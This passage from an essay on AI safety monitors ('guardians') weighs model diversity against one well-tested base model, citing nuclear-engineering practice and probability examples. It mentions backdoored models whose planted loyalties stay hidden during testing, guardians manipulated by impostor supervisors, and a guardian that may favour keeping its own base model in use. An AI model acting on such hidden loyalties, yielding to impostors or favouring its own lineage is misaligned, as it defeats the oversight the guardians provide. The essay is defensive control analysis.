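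Three transformers from different developers would belong in the last group at best. The NRC's combination for that group also includes functional and signal diversity, so different suppliers alone would not meet it. Functional and signal diversity are the easiest categories for guardians to adopt, because neither requires another base model. For example, a confident message from a supposed supervisor can't change the reading on an electricity meter.

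But nuclear practice hasn't produced a reliable way to score diversity. The 2010 study includes a scoring method, but according to the 2024 guidance, nobody has benchmarked it and it shouldn't be the sole basis for a decision. In *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp surveyed research, standards and civil aircraft programmes and found no preferred way to protect against such failures.

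### Checks that don't use a language model

The right backup for each guardian depends mainly on how fast the guardian has to act. DNA orders can usually wait a day, so a human expert can review the doubtful ones. An ordinary program can also compare every order with a list of known dangerous sequences. The program will miss new dangerous sequences, but it can't be persuaded to make an exception.

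Network attacks can spread too fast for people to approve each response, but ordinary software can still limit the damage from a faulty guardian. For example, it could block the guardian from disconnecting more than 20 machines an hour without a person's approval. Engineers could prove mathematically that the software enforces this limit, though not that the guardian chooses the right 20 machines. The limit would also slow the guardian down in a real mass attack, so someone has to decide whether it is worse to disconnect healthy machines or to respond too slowly.

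For the training guardian, a meter can show that a data centre is using far more electricity than its reported work requires, but an inspector would have to find out what the centre is training.

These backups work only if they get their information independently. An expert who reads the DNA guardian's summary of an order, instead of the order itself, may repeat the guardian's mistake. People may also share some of the models' biases, and an expert who gets hundreds of cases a day will soon approve them carelessly.

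### How many lineages are there?

The studies described so far include models from at least nine developers that pretrain their own: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Nine is only a rough starting point for counting separate lineages, because other developers also pretrain models and some of these nine may have trained theirs on one another's outputs. Counting finished products doesn't show how many lineages there are. Xu and Sheng's 76 derivatives came from only six families, and Câmara, who founded a company that sells an alternative, argues that most models deployed outside the United States and China descend from a small number of base families.

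The number is even smaller if each lineage counts only to the extent that its errors are independent of the others'. Kohli's panel would provide fewer than three independent votes even if it had an unlimited number of similar models. By the same formula, the two most accurate models in the *FinGREAT* accounting test together provide only about 1.1 independent votes. Some of the overlap in errors comes from difficult questions, so these figures probably understate how different the models are. Still, a government may not be able to buy three highly capable, independent guardians at any price.

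### The case for one well-tested base model

Testing takes time and skilled people, and each extra base model leaves less of both for the others. Suppose a base model starts with a 32% chance of having a hidden serious flaw, and each month of testing halves that chance. If three guardians share one base model, three months of testing reduce the chance to 4%. If each guardian has its own base model and each model gets one month of testing, each has a 16% chance. If the flaws are independent, using separate models lowers the chance that all three guardians have one from 4% to 0.4%, but raises the chance that at least one does from 4% to 41%. The shared model is much safer if any single failure would be a disaster, or if attackers can pick the weakest guardian.

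Relying on quality rather than diversity has precedents. The NRC's 2010 study found that practice outside the nuclear industry ranged from extensive diversity to none, with some systems depending almost entirely on redundant copies of high-quality modules and several layers of defence. It attributed the limited use of diversity to trust in careful engineering, constraints such as weight and cost, and a willingness to accept some risk. Auditors also get better at examining a model they know well.

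This argument depends on testing finding the flaws that matter. Extra months of testing will probably find more gaps in a model's knowledge, but may do little to reveal a planted loyalty that stays inactive during tests or a disposition that appears only in a crisis. If testing never lowers the chance of such a flaw, concentrating testing on one model doesn't help against it, and sharing the model gives the flaw to every guardian. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes diversity as protection against uncertainty, which engineers use more when they are less certain or when failure would be worse. For guardians, uncertainty would be high and failure would be severe.

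Researchers at King's College London go further and argue for variety in AI systems' goals as well as their designs. In a *PNAS Nexus* paper, summarised in the university's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026), they argue mathematically that any AI powerful enough to count as generally intelligent will behave in ways nobody predicted, so perfect alignment can't be guaranteed. They propose an ecosystem of AIs with different goals and values that compete, cooperate and restrain one another, with none allowed to dominate.

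In one experiment, researchers gave models different roles, such as protecting people or protecting the environment, and tried to push them towards extreme positions on provocative ethical questions. Commercial models such as GPT-4 and Claude were hard to push into harmful positions, but this also made them harder to correct once they had gone wrong. Open models were easier to influence and produced a wider range of views, which the researchers consider more resilient.

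The proof supports giving guardians some form of backup, because it rules out relying on any system to be perfect. It doesn't show that several imperfect systems are safer than one. That depends on how often each fails and whether they fail together. The experiment is also a poor match for a guardian's work. A model that changes its view easily adds variety to a debate, but a guardian that does so may release a pathogen when a stranger claims to be its supervisor. Giving guardians different values would also make it harder to say what any of them is supposed to do. The three guardians need to notice different evidence and make different mistakes, which they can do while sharing the goal of preventing catastrophes.

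### What would suit the three guardians?

The cheapest improvement is to give each guardian a backup that isn't a language model, as described above. This helps whether or not the base model has a flaw, and a government could start with it while looking for a second model lineage.

The next step is to move one guardian to a different base model. In the earlier example, where half of each guardian's failures came from a flaw in the common base, this would cut the chance that all three fail from 0.050 to about 0.005. Three separate base models would cut it to 0.001. Moving one guardian therefore achieves most of the reduction, and auditors have to learn two base models instead of three. These figures assume that different base models have nothing in common, so the real gains would be smaller.

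The training guardian is the best one to move to a new supplier's base model. It reviews the network guardian's decisions, so the two face the same cases and a shared blind spot does direct harm. It also judges training runs that might produce replacements for the other guardians' base model, and it shouldn't share any preference they have for keeping that model in use. The DNA and network guardians rarely judge the same case, so sharing a base model does less harm there. After the move, the training guardian would still have a conflict of interest when judging its own developer's runs, which makes the electricity meter and the human inspector especially important.

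The government should choose the second base model by testing it alongside the first on cases both guardians would review, and by checking the lineage of both models. A somewhat weaker model could still be worth using. If the new training guardian failed 20% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that all three fail would be about 0.011, still far below 0.050. But twice as many dangerous training runs would get past it, so the choice depends on whether the government is more worried about a single dangerous run or about all three guardians failing at once. If it can afford to test only one base model properly, it should probably keep all three guardians on that model and spend what is left on the meters, programs and inspectors.
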